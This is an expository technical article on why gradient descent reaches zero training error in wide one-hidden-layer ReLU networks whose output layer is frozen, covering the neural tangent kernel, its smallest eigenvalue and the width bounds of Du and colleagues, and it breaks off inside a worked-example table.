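# Zero training error in wide one-hidden-layer networks when only the hidden layer is trained: the convergence guarantees

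## The network, the frozen output layer and what zero training error means

In a neural network with one hidden layer, each hidden neuron computes a weighted sum of the input's coordinates and applies a simple nonlinear function to it. The output layer then computes a weighted sum of the neurons' values. Training adjusts the weights so that the outputs match known answers, called labels, on a set of examples. The usual method is gradient descent, which takes many small steps, each in the direction that lowers the error fastest.

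The training error is not a convex function of the weights. It can have points where no small step reduces it even though it is lower elsewhere, so general theory does not guarantee that gradient descent reaches the lowest error. In practice, wide networks routinely end with almost no error on their training examples. Around 2018 several groups proved that this must happen if the hidden layer is wide enough. *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-Parameterized Neural Networks* (Du, Poczós and colleagues, 2018) proves it for a network whose output weights stay fixed at their random starting values while the hidden weights are trained. This network is simple enough that linear algebra and standard probability bounds suffice to analyze a whole training run.

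### The model

The training set holds n examples. Each input x_i is a list of d numbers, and each label y_i is a single number. The hidden layer has m neurons, and m is the width of the network. Neuron r has a weight vector w_r with d coordinates and one output weight a_r. The network is

f(x) = (1/√m) Σ_r a_r ReLU(w_r·x), with r running from 1 to m,

where ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A neuron is "on" for an input when w_r·x is at least zero; otherwise it is off and contributes nothing. Du and colleagues draw every coordinate of every w_r from the standard normal (Gaussian) distribution, and every a_r from +1 and −1 with equal odds. After that the a_r never change.

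The factor 1/√m keeps the size of the starting output from growing with the width. If the input x has length one, which most of the theorems assume for convenience, then w_r·x starts as a standard normal number. The random signs make the m contributions partly cancel, and f(x) starts with mean zero and variance one half at any width. Some papers choose the signs slightly differently. *Towards moderate overparameterization* (Oymak and Soltanolkotabi, 2019) gives all output weights the same size and makes exactly half of them positive and half negative. *The Interpolation Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (Montanari and Zhong, 2020) pairs each neuron with another that has the same starting weights and the opposite sign, so the output starts at exactly zero.

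With enough neurons of positive and of negative output weight, a network with a frozen output layer can represent whatever a fully trainable one can. Since ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for positive c, a neuron with output weight 5 computes the same function as one with output weight 1 and hidden weights five times as large, so only the sign of the output weight a_r matters. The output layer also has only m weights, compared with m·d in the hidden layer. Montanari and Zhong remark that training the output weights too would leave their results essentially unchanged when d is large.

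### Gradient descent, SGD and zero training error

Write W for all the hidden weights together. The squared loss adds up the squared errors on the training set:

L(W) = ½ Σ_i (f(x_i) − y_i)².

Gradient descent updates every neuron at once, with a step size η:

w_r(k+1) = w_r(k) − η · (1/√m) Σ_i (f(x_i) − y_i) a_r x_i 1{w_r(k)·x_i ≥ 0}.

Here k counts the steps, and the last factor is 1 if neuron r is on for example i and 0 if it is off. So each example pulls w_r along the direction of its own input, in proportion to the current error on that example, and only if the neuron is on. (ReLU has no derivative at zero; the formula settles that case by convention, as software does.)

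Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) replaces the sum by a single term. At each step it picks one example i at random and applies

w_r(k+1) = w_r(k) − η · (1/√m) (f(x_i) − y_i) a_r x_i 1{w_r(k)·x_i ≥ 0}.

One such step is about n times cheaper than a full gradient step, but it follows a noisy estimate of the true direction.

"Zero training error" means that L(W(k)) tends to zero as k grows. The loss need not equal zero after any finite number of steps. In the theorems of Du and colleagues, it shrinks by at least a constant factor per step, so reaching a loss of ε takes a number of steps proportional to log(1/ε). For classification with labels +1 and −1, it is enough for f(x_i) to have the right sign on every training example. A loss below ½ guarantees this, because every error is then smaller than 1.

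### Networks fit random labels

Much of the interest in this question goes back to an experiment by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They replaced the labels in CIFAR10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, with random ones and trained standard networks by SGD with unchanged settings. A network with one hidden layer of 512 ReLU neurons got 99.34% of the random training labels right. Larger convolutional networks, the kind people use for images, reached 100% or close to it, and training took only a small constant factor longer than on the true labels. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million images and a thousand classes, a network fitted 95.2% of the random labels without tuning.

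The small network closely resembles the frozen model, but Zhang and colleagues trained both of its layers and gave it ten outputs. The lesson of their experiment still applies to the frozen model. Random labels have no regular relationship to the images, so such a relationship cannot explain why the optimisation is easy. A theorem that explains the experiment has to hold for arbitrary labels.

Montanari and Zhong ask separately whether some setting of the weights fits the data, whether training reaches such a setting, and whether the fitted network predicts well on new inputs. The random-label experiment on CIFAR10 shows that the answers can differ. SGD found a nearly perfect fit, but the small network's accuracy on new images was 10.61%, about what guessing gives. With the true labels, the same network fitted the training set completely and got 50.51% on new images. *Benign interpolation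 and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why the random-label result is a problem for classical learning theory. If the functions that such a network can effectively produce formed a simple class, its training error on random labels should have been high, but it was not. The convergence theorems address only whether training reaches a fit, so a network they cover could still be useless on new data.

### Counting parameters, and fits built by hand

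A perfect fit requires the network to satisfy n equations, f(x_i) = y_i. The hidden layer has m·d trainable weights, so it is natural to compare m·d with n, and a network is overparametrised when m·d is larger than n.

A short argument makes the count rigorous for the frozen ReLU network. The activation pattern records which neurons are on for which training inputs. Under a fixed pattern, the n predictions depend linearly on the weights, so the prediction vectors the network can reach lie in a linear subspace of dimension at most m·d. There are finitely many patterns, so if m·d is smaller than n, these subspaces cannot fill the n-dimensional space of label vectors, and for almost every choice of labels no weights give zero training error.

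The argument depends on ReLU. Montanari and Zhong point out that with a suitably jagged, "sawlike" activation function, a constant number of neurons can memorise any number of points to any fixed accuracy, but such fits are fragile. They prove that n can exceed m·d by at most a logarithmic factor if the weights stay polynomially bounded in d and the network must classify random labels with a margin that is not tiny. A similar count holds for deeper networks. According to *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth* (2026), fitting arbitrary real labels requires width squared times depth, which is roughly the number of weights, to be of order n.

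Conversely, a number of neurons proportional to n/d is enough for a fit to exist. *Network size and weights size for memorization with two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Eldan and colleagues, 2020) shows that 4⌈n/d⌉ ReLU neurons, each with a bias (an adjustable constant added to its weighted sum), can fit any real labels as long as no hyperplane contains more than d of the inputs. The construction takes d of the points and draws a hyperplane through them. Four neurons, two with positive and two with negative output weight, then form a function that is zero at all other data points and linear on these d, and solving d linear equations makes it match their labels. Repeating this for each further group of d points fits the whole data set. For 50,000 inputs with 2,352 coordinates each, the size of the cropped CIFAR10 images, this takes 88 neurons for a single output.

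Training is unlikely to find this network. To respond to d points and no others, the neurons must switch on and off within a very thin slab, which takes huge weights that almost cancel. Bubeck and colleagues calculate that on random data the total weight is more than n times the smallest attainable. Zhang and colleagues also construct a network by hand, using an even simpler method and 2n + d weights. They project all inputs onto one line, put a ReLU kink just before each point, and solve for the output weights one at a time. Du and colleagues stress that the existence of a network that fits the data does not explain why gradient descent from a random start should find one.

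### Why descent could fail

A small example shows that the loss is not convex in the hidden weights. With one-dimensional inputs, two ReLU neurons with output weight +1, and the factor 1/√m ignored, the hidden weights (1, −1) give f(x) = |x|, and so do the swapped weights (−1, 1). Their midpoint, (0, 0), gives zero output everywhere. If the labels are |x|, the loss is zero at both ends of this segment and positive in the middle, which cannot happen with a convex function.

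Each activation pattern has its own region of weight space, and within a region the loss is a convex quadratic in the hidden weights. The difficulty arises at the boundaries between regions, where some neuron switches on or off for some input and the gradient can jump. *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks Have a Favorable Loss Landscape* (Karhadkar, Murray and colleagues, 2023) works out this picture in detail. Four inputs in general position in the plane already allow a single neuron eight patterns, so ten neurons have more than a billion regions.

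Gradient descent can get stuck in some of these regions at any width. If all inputs lie on one side of a hyperplane through the origin, there are weights that turn every neuron off for every training example. The output and gradient are then zero, so descent never moves. A random start makes this unlikely, since each neuron is off for the first example with probability one half, and all m of them are off for it with probability 2^(−m). Greater width can make training unlikely to start at such a point or reach one.

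Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018), in *Small nonlinearities in activation functions create bad local minima in neural networks*, show that spurious local minima, meaning local minima that are not global, can exist even without dead neurons. Their network has biases, and both layers are trained. They choose weights that turn every neuron on for every example, so that the network behaves locally like a linear model, and set it to the best linear fit. No small change to the weights improves this fit. Unless a linear model fits the data perfectly, this is a spurious local minimum, and there are infinitely many such minima at every width of two or more.

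Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, tested whether gradient descent actually ends up near spurious local minima. They fixed all output weights at 1 and trained only the hidden weights. The labels came from a target network of the same form with orthogonal weight vectors, so a perfect fit existed. For each pair of target and trained network sizes, they ran gradient descent from 1,000 random starts. They then confirmed by computer, using exact arithmetic, that the suspicious end points lie next to spurious minima.

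| Neurons in the target network | Runs trapped, equal width | Runs trapped, one extra neuron | Runs trapped, two extra neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | none | none |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% | none |
| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% | none |
| 18 | 90% | 36.9% | none |

A little extra width helps a lot here. *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2022) later proved that, for several symmetric families of spurious minima, adding one or two neurons turns the minima into saddle points, where the loss can still be decreased. However, Safran and Shamir minimised the expected loss over Gaussian inputs rather than the loss on a finite training set, and their largest network had 20 neurons. Their experiment shows that spurious minima are a real danger and that extra width reduces it, but it gives no rule for how much width is enough for n arbitrary examples.

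For a finite training set of n examples, let J be the matrix of derivatives of the n predictions with respect to the m·d hidden weights. The gradient of the loss is Jᵀ times the residual, the vector of errors f(x_i) − y_i. If the n rows of J are linearly independent, which requires m·d ≥ n, the gradient is zero only where the residual is zero, so every stationary point fits the data perfectly. Soudry and Carmon (2016), in *No bad local minima*, prove that with mild overparametrisation and dropout-like random noise on the neurons, the training error is zero at every differentiable local minimum for almost every data set. Karhadkar and colleagues need no such noise. They show that if m·d ≥ n and m is at least of the order of log(n/(εd)), all but a fraction ε of the activation patterns have no differentiable stationary points with nonzero training error. If d < n, their count includes patterns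 that no choice of weights produces.

Neither result establishes where gradient descent goes. Du and colleagues object that the kinks in the loss make it hard to show that descent even converges to a differentiable local minimum. A result about most regions also doesn't help if training ends up in one of the others. A smooth activation allows a much stronger result. With z² in place of ReLU, Soltanolkotabi, Javanmard and Lee (2017) prove in *Theoretical insights into the optimization landscape of over-parameterized shallow neural networks* that hidden-layer-only training has no spurious local minima for any data set, provided that m ≥ 2d and that at least d output weights are positive and at least d are negative. No equally general guarantee holds for ReLU, as the dead region shows.

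### Freezing the hidden layer instead

Freezing the hidden layer at its random weights and training only the a_r avoids all these difficulties. The network is then linear in the trained weights, and the loss is ½‖Φa − y‖², where Φ is the n-by-m matrix of the neurons' values on the training inputs. This is a convex least-squares problem, with the textbook solution a = Φᵀ(ΦΦᵀ)⁻¹y whenever Φ has n independent rows. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi prove that for well-spread inputs the rows are independent with high probability once m exceeds n by logarithmic factors. Gradient descent then reaches zero training error.

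Training only the output layer leaves m adjustable weights instead of m·d, so fitting arbitrary labels needs at least n neurons. For 50,000 examples with 2,352 coordinates each, that means at least 50,000 neurons, whereas the hidden layer has more weights than examples with only 22. Zhang and colleagues used 512 neurons, which is far too few for the least-squares argument but plenty by the count m·d. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi conclude that a theory requiring widths of order n would explain little about networks used in practice, whose hidden layers often have far fewer neurons than there are training examples. Du and colleagues note that training the output layer and training the hidden layer also produce different functions, even when both fit the training set perfectly.

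Training only the hidden layer thus gives more trainable parameters but a non-convex optimisation problem. Du and colleagues handle the non-convexity by tracking the n predictions during training instead of the m·d weights. An n-by-n matrix, the neural tangent kernel, determines how those predictions change.

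## How a fixed kernel governs the shrinking of the training error

Du and colleagues first analyse gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The weights then move continuously in time t, and a differential equation takes the place of the update rule:

dw_r/dt = (1/√m) Σ_j (y_j − u_j) a_r x_j 1{w_r·x_j ≥ 0}.

Here u_j is the current prediction f(x_j), and u and y are the lists of all n predictions and all n labels.

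### From moving weights to moving predictions

The chain rule converts the motion of the weights into the motion of the predictions. The derivative of u_i with respect to w_r is (1/√m) a_r x_i 1{w_r·x_i ≥ 0}. Taking its inner product with dw_r/dt and adding up over all neurons gives

du_i/dt = Σ_j (y_j − u_j) · (1/m) Σ_r a_r² (x_i·x_j) 1{w_r·x_i ≥ 0} 1{w_r·x_j ≥ 0}.

Every a_r is +1 or −1, so a_r² is 1 and the output weights drop out. What multiplies the error on example j is a single number,

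H_ij = (x_i·x_j) × (the share of neurons that are on for both x_i and x_j).

In vector form the equation is

du/dt = H(t)(y − u).

The entry H_ij measures how strongly an error on example j moves the prediction on example i. If two inputs are orthogonal, their entry is zero, and correcting one prediction has no immediate effect on the other.

Each entry is also the inner product of the gradients of the outputs on x_i and x_j, so H = JJᵀ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the n predictions. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) gave this object its name and defined it for networks of any depth. Because zᵀHz = ‖Jᵀz‖² for every vector z, H has no negative eigenvalues, so gradient flow never increases the training error. The rank of H is at most m·d, the number of hidden weights. If there are fewer hidden weights than examples, H has a zero eigenvalue at every moment,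 and the part of the error along the corresponding eigenvector does not shrink at that moment.

This equation is exact at any width, except at the kinks of ReLU, where the velocity of a weight vector may not be unique. The problem is still non-convex, since H changes with the weights, but H depends on them only through the activation pattern. Doubling all the hidden weights doubles every prediction and leaves H unchanged. Changing the direction of a neuron's weight vector also leaves H unchanged, as long as the neuron does not switch on or off for any training input. In the dead region, H is the zero matrix.

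If the activation pattern never changed, H would be constant and the equation would be linear, with an explicit solution. In a very wide network, so few neurons switch on or off during training that H stays close to its starting value, which therefore determines how the training error shrinks.

### The matrix at infinite width

At the start the neurons are independent random draws, so the share of them that are on for both x_i and x_j settles, as m grows, at the probability that a single random neuron is on for both. Only the component of w in the plane of the two inputs matters, and its direction is uniformly random. The neuron is on for x_i when this direction lies within 90 degrees of x_i, and on for x_j when it lies within 90 degrees of x_j. If the inputs are at an angle θ, the two half-planes overlap in a wedge of angle π − θ, out of a full circle of 2π. For inputs of length one, cos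 θ = x_i·x_j, and the limiting matrix, written H∞, has the entries

H∞_ij = x_i·x_j (π − arccos(x_i·x_j)) / (2π).

Arora, Du and colleagues (2019) base their analysis in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* on this formula. The matrix depends only on the inputs, not on the labels or the random weights, so one can compute it before training. Every diagonal entry is ½, so the n eigenvalues average ½ and the smallest, λ0, is at most ½.

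For a network of finite width m, Du and colleagues use a standard inequality for averages of independent variables to show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every entry of H(0) is within a constant times √(log(n/δ)/m) of its limit. A width of order (n²/λ0²)·log(n/δ) is then enough to keep the smallest eigenvalue of H(0) above ¾λ0.

### Why the smallest eigenvalue is positive

If λ0 were zero, an error along the corresponding eigenvector would never shrink in the infinite-width equation. Du and colleagues prove that λ0 is positive whenever no two inputs are parallel.

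Suppose zᵀH∞z = 0 for some vector z. This quantity is the average, over random w, of the squared length of

Σ_i z_i x_i 1{w·x_i ≥ 0},

so the sum must be zero for almost every w. Now pick one input x_i and consider the hyperplane of weight vectors with w·x_i = 0. Since no other input is parallel to x_i, the other inputs have different hyperplanes, and these cannot cover the first one. Some point on it lies on none of the others. Moving w across the hyperplane near that point switches the neuron on for x_i and leaves it unchanged for every other input, so the sum jumps by z_i x_i. But it was zero on both sides, so z_i = 0. The same argument works for each i in turn. Hence z = 0, and H∞ has no zero eigenvalue.

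Requiring that no two inputs be parallel is sufficient but stricter than necessary. Two opposite inputs, x and −x, count as parallel, but on their own they cause no problem because their off-diagonal entry is zero and both eigenvalues are ½. Two identical inputs give the eigenvalue 0 with eigenvector (1, −1). This is unavoidable, since no network can output two different values for the same input.

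Exponential decay follows in two lines. Suppose the smallest eigenvalue of H(t) stays above λ0/2 throughout training. Then

d/dt ‖y − u‖² = −2 (y − u)ᵀ H(t) (y − u) ≤ −λ0 ‖y − u‖²,

and therefore ‖y − u(t)‖² ≤ exp(−λ0 t) ‖y − u(0)‖².

The factor ½ in the assumption allows H to drift from H∞. If H stayed fixed at H∞, the exponent would be 2λ0 t. The width doesn't appear in the rate in either case. Extra neurons help keep H(t) near H∞ but don't otherwise improve the guaranteed speed.

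### An example with two inputs

Take two unit inputs at an angle of 60 degrees. Their inner product is ½, and a random neuron is on for both with probability 1/3, so the off-diagonal entry is 1/6:

H∞ = [ 1/2 1/6 ; 1/6 1/2 ].

The eigenvectors are (1, 1) and (1, −1), with eigenvalues 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 and 1/2 − 1/6 = 1/3. The sum of the two errors therefore decays like exp(−2t/3), and their difference like exp(−t/3). The network fits what the two labels have in common faster than it learns to tell the two inputs apart.

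At an angle of 0.1 radian (just under 6 degrees), the off-diagonal entry rises to about 0.482, so the eigenvalues become 0.982 and 0.018. The table shows how long gradient flow takes to cut the error to 1% of its starting size, if the predictions start at zero and H stays at H∞.

| Angle between the inputs | Eigenvalue for (1, 1) | Time to fit labels (1, 1) | Eigenvalue for (1, −1) | Time to fit labels (1, −1) |
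|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 degrees | 0.667 | 6.9 | 0.333 | 13.8 |
| 0.1 radian | 0.982 | 4.7 | 0.018 | 251 |

As the two inputs move closer together, the error shrinks slightly faster in one direction and much more slowly in the other. The slowdown occurs because, at an angle of 0.1 radian, only about 3% of random neurons are on for one input and off for the other, and the neurons that are on for both respond almost identically. When the angle θ is small, the smaller eigenvalue is close to θ/(2π), so halving the angle roughly doubles the time needed to reduce the error in the slower direction.

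The slow direction matters only if the labels have a component along it. With labels (1, 0.9) and the same angle of 0.1 radian, the component along (1, −1) makes up less than 0.3% of the initial squared error. Once the fast direction has converged, the norm of the error is about 5% of its initial value, and removing that remainder takes as long as before.

### How the data set determines λ0

With more than two inputs, the smallest eigenvalue λ0 of the full matrix is never larger than the smaller eigenvalue of the 2×2 matrix for any two of them. A single pair of near-duplicates at an angle θ therefore keeps λ0 below roughly θ/(2π), even among a million examples.

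Well-spread inputs behave much better. Expanding the closed form as a power series in s = x_i·x_j gives

H∞_ij = s/4 + s²/(2π) + s⁴/(12π) + …,

in which all the coefficients are positive. The matrix of entrywise squares (x_i·x_j)² is itself a matrix of inner products. It compares the lists of all products of two coordinates of x_i and of x_j. None of the terms has a negative eigenvalue, so λ0 is at least 1/(2π) times the smallest eigenvalue of this matrix of squares. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi state their guarantees in terms of that eigenvalue. For inputs drawn uniformly from the unit sphere, with d ≤ n ≤ c·d² for a fixed constant c, it is roughly constant. Adding more examples within this range does not drive λ0 towards zero.

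The range follows from the ranks of the terms in the series. The linear term s/4 has rank at most d, so it cannot keep λ0 positive on its own once n exceeds d. The quadratic term has rank at most d(d+1)/2, the number of distinct products of two coordinates, so it can keep λ0 positive for n up to order d². Larger n requires the higher terms.

The guarantee for random inputs does not cover the cropped CIFAR10 images, even though n is only about 1% of d², because photographs are not uniform points on a sphere and many closely resemble one another. The guarantee is far weaker if we know only that every input is at least a distance δ from every other input and from its opposite. The convergence rate that Oymak and Soltanolkotabi prove for such inputs contains δ/n² in place of the constant in the rate for random inputs. For a thousand examples and δ = 0.1, this factor is 10⁻⁷. The two-input example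 shows that the proportionality to δ is real. The factor 1/n² covers the least favourable arrangement of points, and convergence on a given data set may be much faster.

### Each direction has its own speed

The rate exp(−λ0 t) describes only the direction in which the error shrinks most slowly. Let v_1, …, v_n be orthonormal eigenvectors of H∞, with eigenvalues λ_1, …, λ_n. If H stays at H∞, the component of the residual u − y along v_i shrinks as exp(−λ_i t), independently of the others. Under gradient descent with step size η, k steps multiply that component by (1 − ηλ_i)^k.

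Arora and colleagues prove that a finite ReLU network with frozen output weights follows this formula closely. They scale the random starting weights down so that the first predictions are almost zero and the initial residual is essentially −y. If the network is wide enough, then with high probability, at every step k,

‖y − u(k)‖ = √( Σ_i (1 − ηλ_i)^(2k) (v_i·y)² ) ± ε.

Unlike the bound with λ0, this formula estimates the error from both above and below, to within ε. The required width grows as ε shrinks, so for a given network the formula tracks the error only down to the ε that its width allows.

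The quantity (v_i·y)² measures how much of the label vector y lies along the eigenvector v_i. Gradient descent quickly fits labels concentrated on eigenvectors with large eigenvalues. Arora and colleagues computed the eigenvalues and projections for two classes of images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and for two classes from CIFAR. The eigenvalues fall off fast, and the true labels project mainly on the top eigenvectors. The projections of random labels are close to uniform, because a vector of independent coin flips between +1 and −1 has an expected squared projection of exactly 1 on any unit vector. Gradient descent fitted the true labels faster than the random ones, and it was slowest on labels constructed to lie along the eigenvector of λ0.

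This explains why random labels took somewhat longer to fit in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues. The rate with λ0 alone cannot explain the difference because it is the same for all labels. Arora and colleagues also use H∞ to bound the error on new inputs.

Jacot and colleagues had already found the same decomposition for infinitely wide networks. They saw it as a reason to stop training early, since the directions that converge last are typically the noisier ones. For a network 10,000 neurons wide and a batch of 512 MNIST digits, the three largest eigenvalues in their scaling were 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The first direction is almost the constant function, so such a network learns the average label about forty times faster than anything that distinguishes one digit from another.

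### A bound that uses the labels

In *Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime*, Marreddy and Liu (2026) compare the classical guarantee with the actual training of a five-layer convolutional network on 1,000 CIFAR10 images. The loss drops quickly, but the curve predicted from the kernel's smallest eigenvalue is nearly flat. The prediction is too slow because the classical bound treats the whole error as if it lay in the direction where error shrinks most slowly.

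In CIFAR10 measurements averaged over 500 batches of 100 images, the squared projection of the labels onto the kernel's eigenvectors, (v_i·y)², grows roughly like λ_i², apart from the top few eigenvalues. The squared projection of the initial residual, which also includes the network's random initial output, grows roughly like λ_i.

For two close inputs, the slow eigenvector is (1, −1)/√2, so the squared projection of the labels on it is (y_1 − y_2)²/2. If the difference between labels is at most a constant times the distance between inputs, this is at most of order θ². The eigenvalue λ is of order θ, so the squared projection is at most of order λ². Marreddy and Liu prove this for fully connected networks of any depth. For larger data sets that contain a close pair, their theorem establishes the relation for at least one eigenvector, whereas they measured it across most of the spectrum.

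Their convergence bound takes the alignment of the residual as an assumption. If the squared projection of the initial residual on v_i is close to cλ_i for every i, with one constant c, then after k steps the loss is approximately

(c/2) Σ_i λ_i (1 − ηλ_i)^(2k).

The error still shrinks slowly in directions with tiny eigenvalues, but those directions now contain only a tiny share of it. If the eigenvalues also decay like i^(−q) with q > 1, the number of steps needed to reach a loss of ε is at most of order ε^(−q/(q−1)) log(1/ε)/η, a bound that does not grow with n. In experiments, the formula closely matches the measured loss curves.

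Marreddy and Liu's result does not replace λ0 in the guarantees for the ReLU network with a frozen output layer. They train all layers and require the output to be a smooth function of the weights, which rules out ReLU. The width in their theorem also still grows as a power of 1/λ0. Random labels violate the premise that similar inputs have similar labels, so the argument for alignment does not apply to them. A theorem that covers arbitrary labels has to allow for labels that lie in the direction where the error shrinks most slowly.

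### What the infinite-width theorem leaves open

The argument so far has relied on H staying constant during training. Jacot and colleagues proved the first general version of this claim, letting the widths of the hidden layers go to infinity one after another. In this limit, the random kernel at the start of training converges to a fixed one that depends only on the depth, the activation function and the variance of the starting weights. The kernel then stays at that limit during training up to any fixed time T. They train every layer, so their limiting kernel for a network with one hidden layer is a sum of two parts, one for the output weights and one for the hidden weights. Without biases, the part for the hidden weights is H∞, up to a factor that depends on how one scales the inputs.

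Jacot and colleagues also tested how closely finite networks follow the limit. They set the target to the network's starting function plus half of the kernel's second eigenfunction on an MNIST batch, so that in the limit the network should move towards it in a straight line. They trained networks of width 100, 1,000 and 10,000, and the wider ones strayed less from the line. The narrower ones converged faster, which they attribute to growth of the kernel during training. In a separate test with inputs on a circle, the kernel grew visibly over 200 steps at width 500 but hardly changed at width 10,000.

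The theorem does not prove that any finite-width network reaches zero training error. It gives no width at which the kernel is close enough to its limit. It also fixes the time T before the width goes to infinity, whereas zero training error concerns a fixed network as time goes to infinity. The width needed to keep the kernel nearly constant up to time T might grow without bound as T grows. The part about training also requires a twice-differentiable activation, which excludes ReLU, although Jacot and colleagues suspected that this condition was unnecessary and used ReLU in their own experiments. Du and colleagues resolve these problems for ReLU networks with a fixed output layer by proving that, at a finite width, H(t) stays close to H∞ for all time.

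## Why the hidden weights barely move in a very wide network

Du and colleagues prove that a network of finite width fits its training set under gradient flow, with no limit on the training time. Their theorem assumes inputs of length one, labels bounded by a constant, and λ0 > 0. If the width m is at least a constant times n⁶/(λ0⁴δ³), then with probability at least 1 − δ over the random starting weights,

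‖u(t) − y‖² ≤ exp(−λ0 t) ‖u(0) − y‖² for every t ≥ 0.

The required width does not depend on the target training error. Du and colleagues contrast this with an earlier analysis by Li and Liang, who also observed that most activation patterns stay the same during training. The width Li and Liang require grows as the target error shrinks, so their result does not guarantee zero training error at any finite width.

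The last section showed that the training error decays exponentially if the smallest eigenvalue of H(t) never falls below λ0/2. H depends on the weights only through the activation pattern, so it is enough to prove that few neurons switch on or off for any training input. Du and colleagues prove this by showing that no neuron's weight vector moves far from its initial value.

### Many small moves add up

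Training has to change each prediction by an amount of order one, whatever the width. Suppose the weight vector of every neuron that is active on an input x moves by s·a_r·x, for some small s. Each active neuron's contribution to f(x) then changes by a_r²·s/√m = s/√m. About half of the m neurons are active, so f(x) changes by about s√m/2, and raising it by 1 takes s = 2/√m. With 10,000 neurons, each active neuron's weight vector moves by 0.02, while its starting length is about √d.

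At initialization, the neurons' contributions to f(x) mostly cancel because the signs a_r are random. During training, the gradient contains the factor a_r, so each neuron moves in the direction that reduces the error, and the changes add up. Moving each neuron's weights by order 1/√m is therefore enough to change f(x) by order one.

This calculation covers a single example. With n examples, some components of the error shrink slowly, and the neurons keep moving while they do, so the proof has to bound their total movement over training.

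### How far one neuron can travel

At a width of order n²/λ0², up to logarithmic factors, the smallest eigenvalue of H(0) is above ¾λ0 with high probability. It can therefore fall by λ0/4 during training and still be above λ0/2.

Now suppose that the smallest eigenvalue has stayed above λ0/2 up to time t. The squared residual has then decayed at least as fast as exp(−λ0 s), and the residual itself at least as fast as exp(−λ0 s/2). Since every input has length one and every a_r is +1 or −1, neuron r moves at a speed of at most

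(1/√m) Σ_i |u_i(s) − y_i| ≤ √(n/m) · ‖u(s) − y‖.

Integrating this speed over time gives the distance. The integral of exp(−λ0 s/2) over all s ≥ 0 is 2/λ0, so

‖w_r(t) − w_r(0)‖ ≤ 2√n ‖y − u(0)‖ / (√m λ0).

(Du and colleagues state this bound without the factor 2, which changes only the constants.) The bound holds for every neuron and does not grow with t, because the residual decays exponentially. If the residual shrank only like 1/t, the distance could grow without limit.

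### Few neurons start near a switching boundary

Neuron r switches on or off for input x_i when w_r·x_i changes sign. If w_r stays within distance R of its starting value w_r(0), then w_r·x_i changes by at most R, so the neuron can switch only if |w_r(0)·x_i| ≤ R. Since w_r(0)·x_i follows a standard normal distribution, the probability of this is at most 2R/√(2π), or about 0.8R, so very few neurons can switch when R is small.

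Du and colleagues count every neuron that starts close enough to a boundary to flip, whether or not it does. The trained weights are not independent, because each neuron's path depends on the errors, which depend on all the neurons. But whether a neuron starts near a boundary depends only on its starting weights, and these are independent across neurons. The same count covers every weight matrix within the radius, so one probability statement about the starting weights holds throughout training.

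An entry H_ij is x_i·x_j times the share of neurons that are on for both inputs. It can change by at most the share of neurons that could flip for x_i or for x_j, whose expected value is at most 4R/√(2π), about 1.6R. Du and colleagues add up these changes over all n² entries and apply Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative random quantity exceeds 1/δ times its average with probability at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the total change in H is at most 4n²R/(√(2π)δ). This is below the margin λ0/4 if R is a small constant times δλ0/n².

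### The first-exit argument

The reasoning so far is circular. The kernel stays near its initial value if the hidden weights stay near theirs, the weights stay near their initial values if the error decays, and the error decays if the kernel stays near its initial value.

Let R be the distance the hidden weights can move from their initial values with the kernel's smallest eigenvalue still sure to stay above λ0/2. As long as the eigenvalue does stay above λ0/2, each hidden weight vector moves at most R′ = 2√n‖y − u(0)‖/(√m λ0). Since R does not depend on the width m and R′ shrinks like 1/√m, R′ < R when the network is wide enough.

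Suppose some neuron reaches distance R from its starting point, and let t0 be the first time this happens. Up to t0, every neuron is within R of its start, so the eigenvalue is at least λ0/2 and the error decays exponentially. By the travel bound, no neuron has then moved further than R′ by time t0. This contradicts the assumption that one has moved R, because R is larger than R′. So no neuron ever reaches distance R, and the exponential decay continues forever.

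The argument relies on the neurons moving continuously. A neuron must cross the surface of the ball of radius R to leave it, and all the estimates still hold just before it crosses. Gradient descent moves the neurons in discrete steps, so it needs a modified proof.

### Where n⁶/(λ0⁴δ³) comes from

The width m must be large enough that R′ < R. Since R′ is proportional to 1/√m, the required width scales with the square of the other factors in R′/R.

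| Ingredient | Contribution to the width |
|---|---|
| Allowed radius R, of order δλ0/n² | n⁴ / (λ0² δ²) |
| Time over which neurons keep moving, of order 1/λ0 | 1/λ0² |
| Factor √n in the speed of a neuron | n |
| Squared initial error ‖y − u(0)‖², of order n/δ | n/δ |
| Product | n⁶ / (λ0⁴ δ³) |

The expected initial squared error is at most a constant times n, because the labels are bounded and each initial prediction has variance one half. The extra factor of 1/δ comes from applying Markov's inequality a second time.

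A width of about n²/λ0² is enough to make the kernel accurate at initialization, but keeping it stable during training requires far more. If halving the angle between two nearly identical inputs halves λ0, the width required by the guarantee rises by a factor of 16.

Freezing the output layer shortens this proof, but the mechanism does not depend on it. Du and colleagues also treat gradient flow on both layers. Training the output weights adds a second matrix to the kernel. This matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so it cannot slow the decay. The proof must also bound how far the output weights move. The convergence rate stays the same, and the required width grows only by a factor of log(m/δ).

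### A worked example with 16 inputs

Take n = 16 inputs of length one with labels +1 and −1, so that ‖y‖ = 4. Let λ0 = 0.05, and pair the neurons so that the network's initial output is zero. The travel bound is then 2·4·4/(0.05√m) = 640/√m. The next table shows the chain of bounds for several widths, and its last column must stay below λ0/4 = 0.0125.

| Width m | Furthest a neuron can move | Chance that a neuron can flip for a given input | Bound on expected kernel drift |
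|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹¹ | 2.0·10⁻³ | 1.6·10⁻³ | 0.052 |
| 10¹² | 6.4·10⁻⁴ | 5.1·10⁻⁴ | 0.016 |
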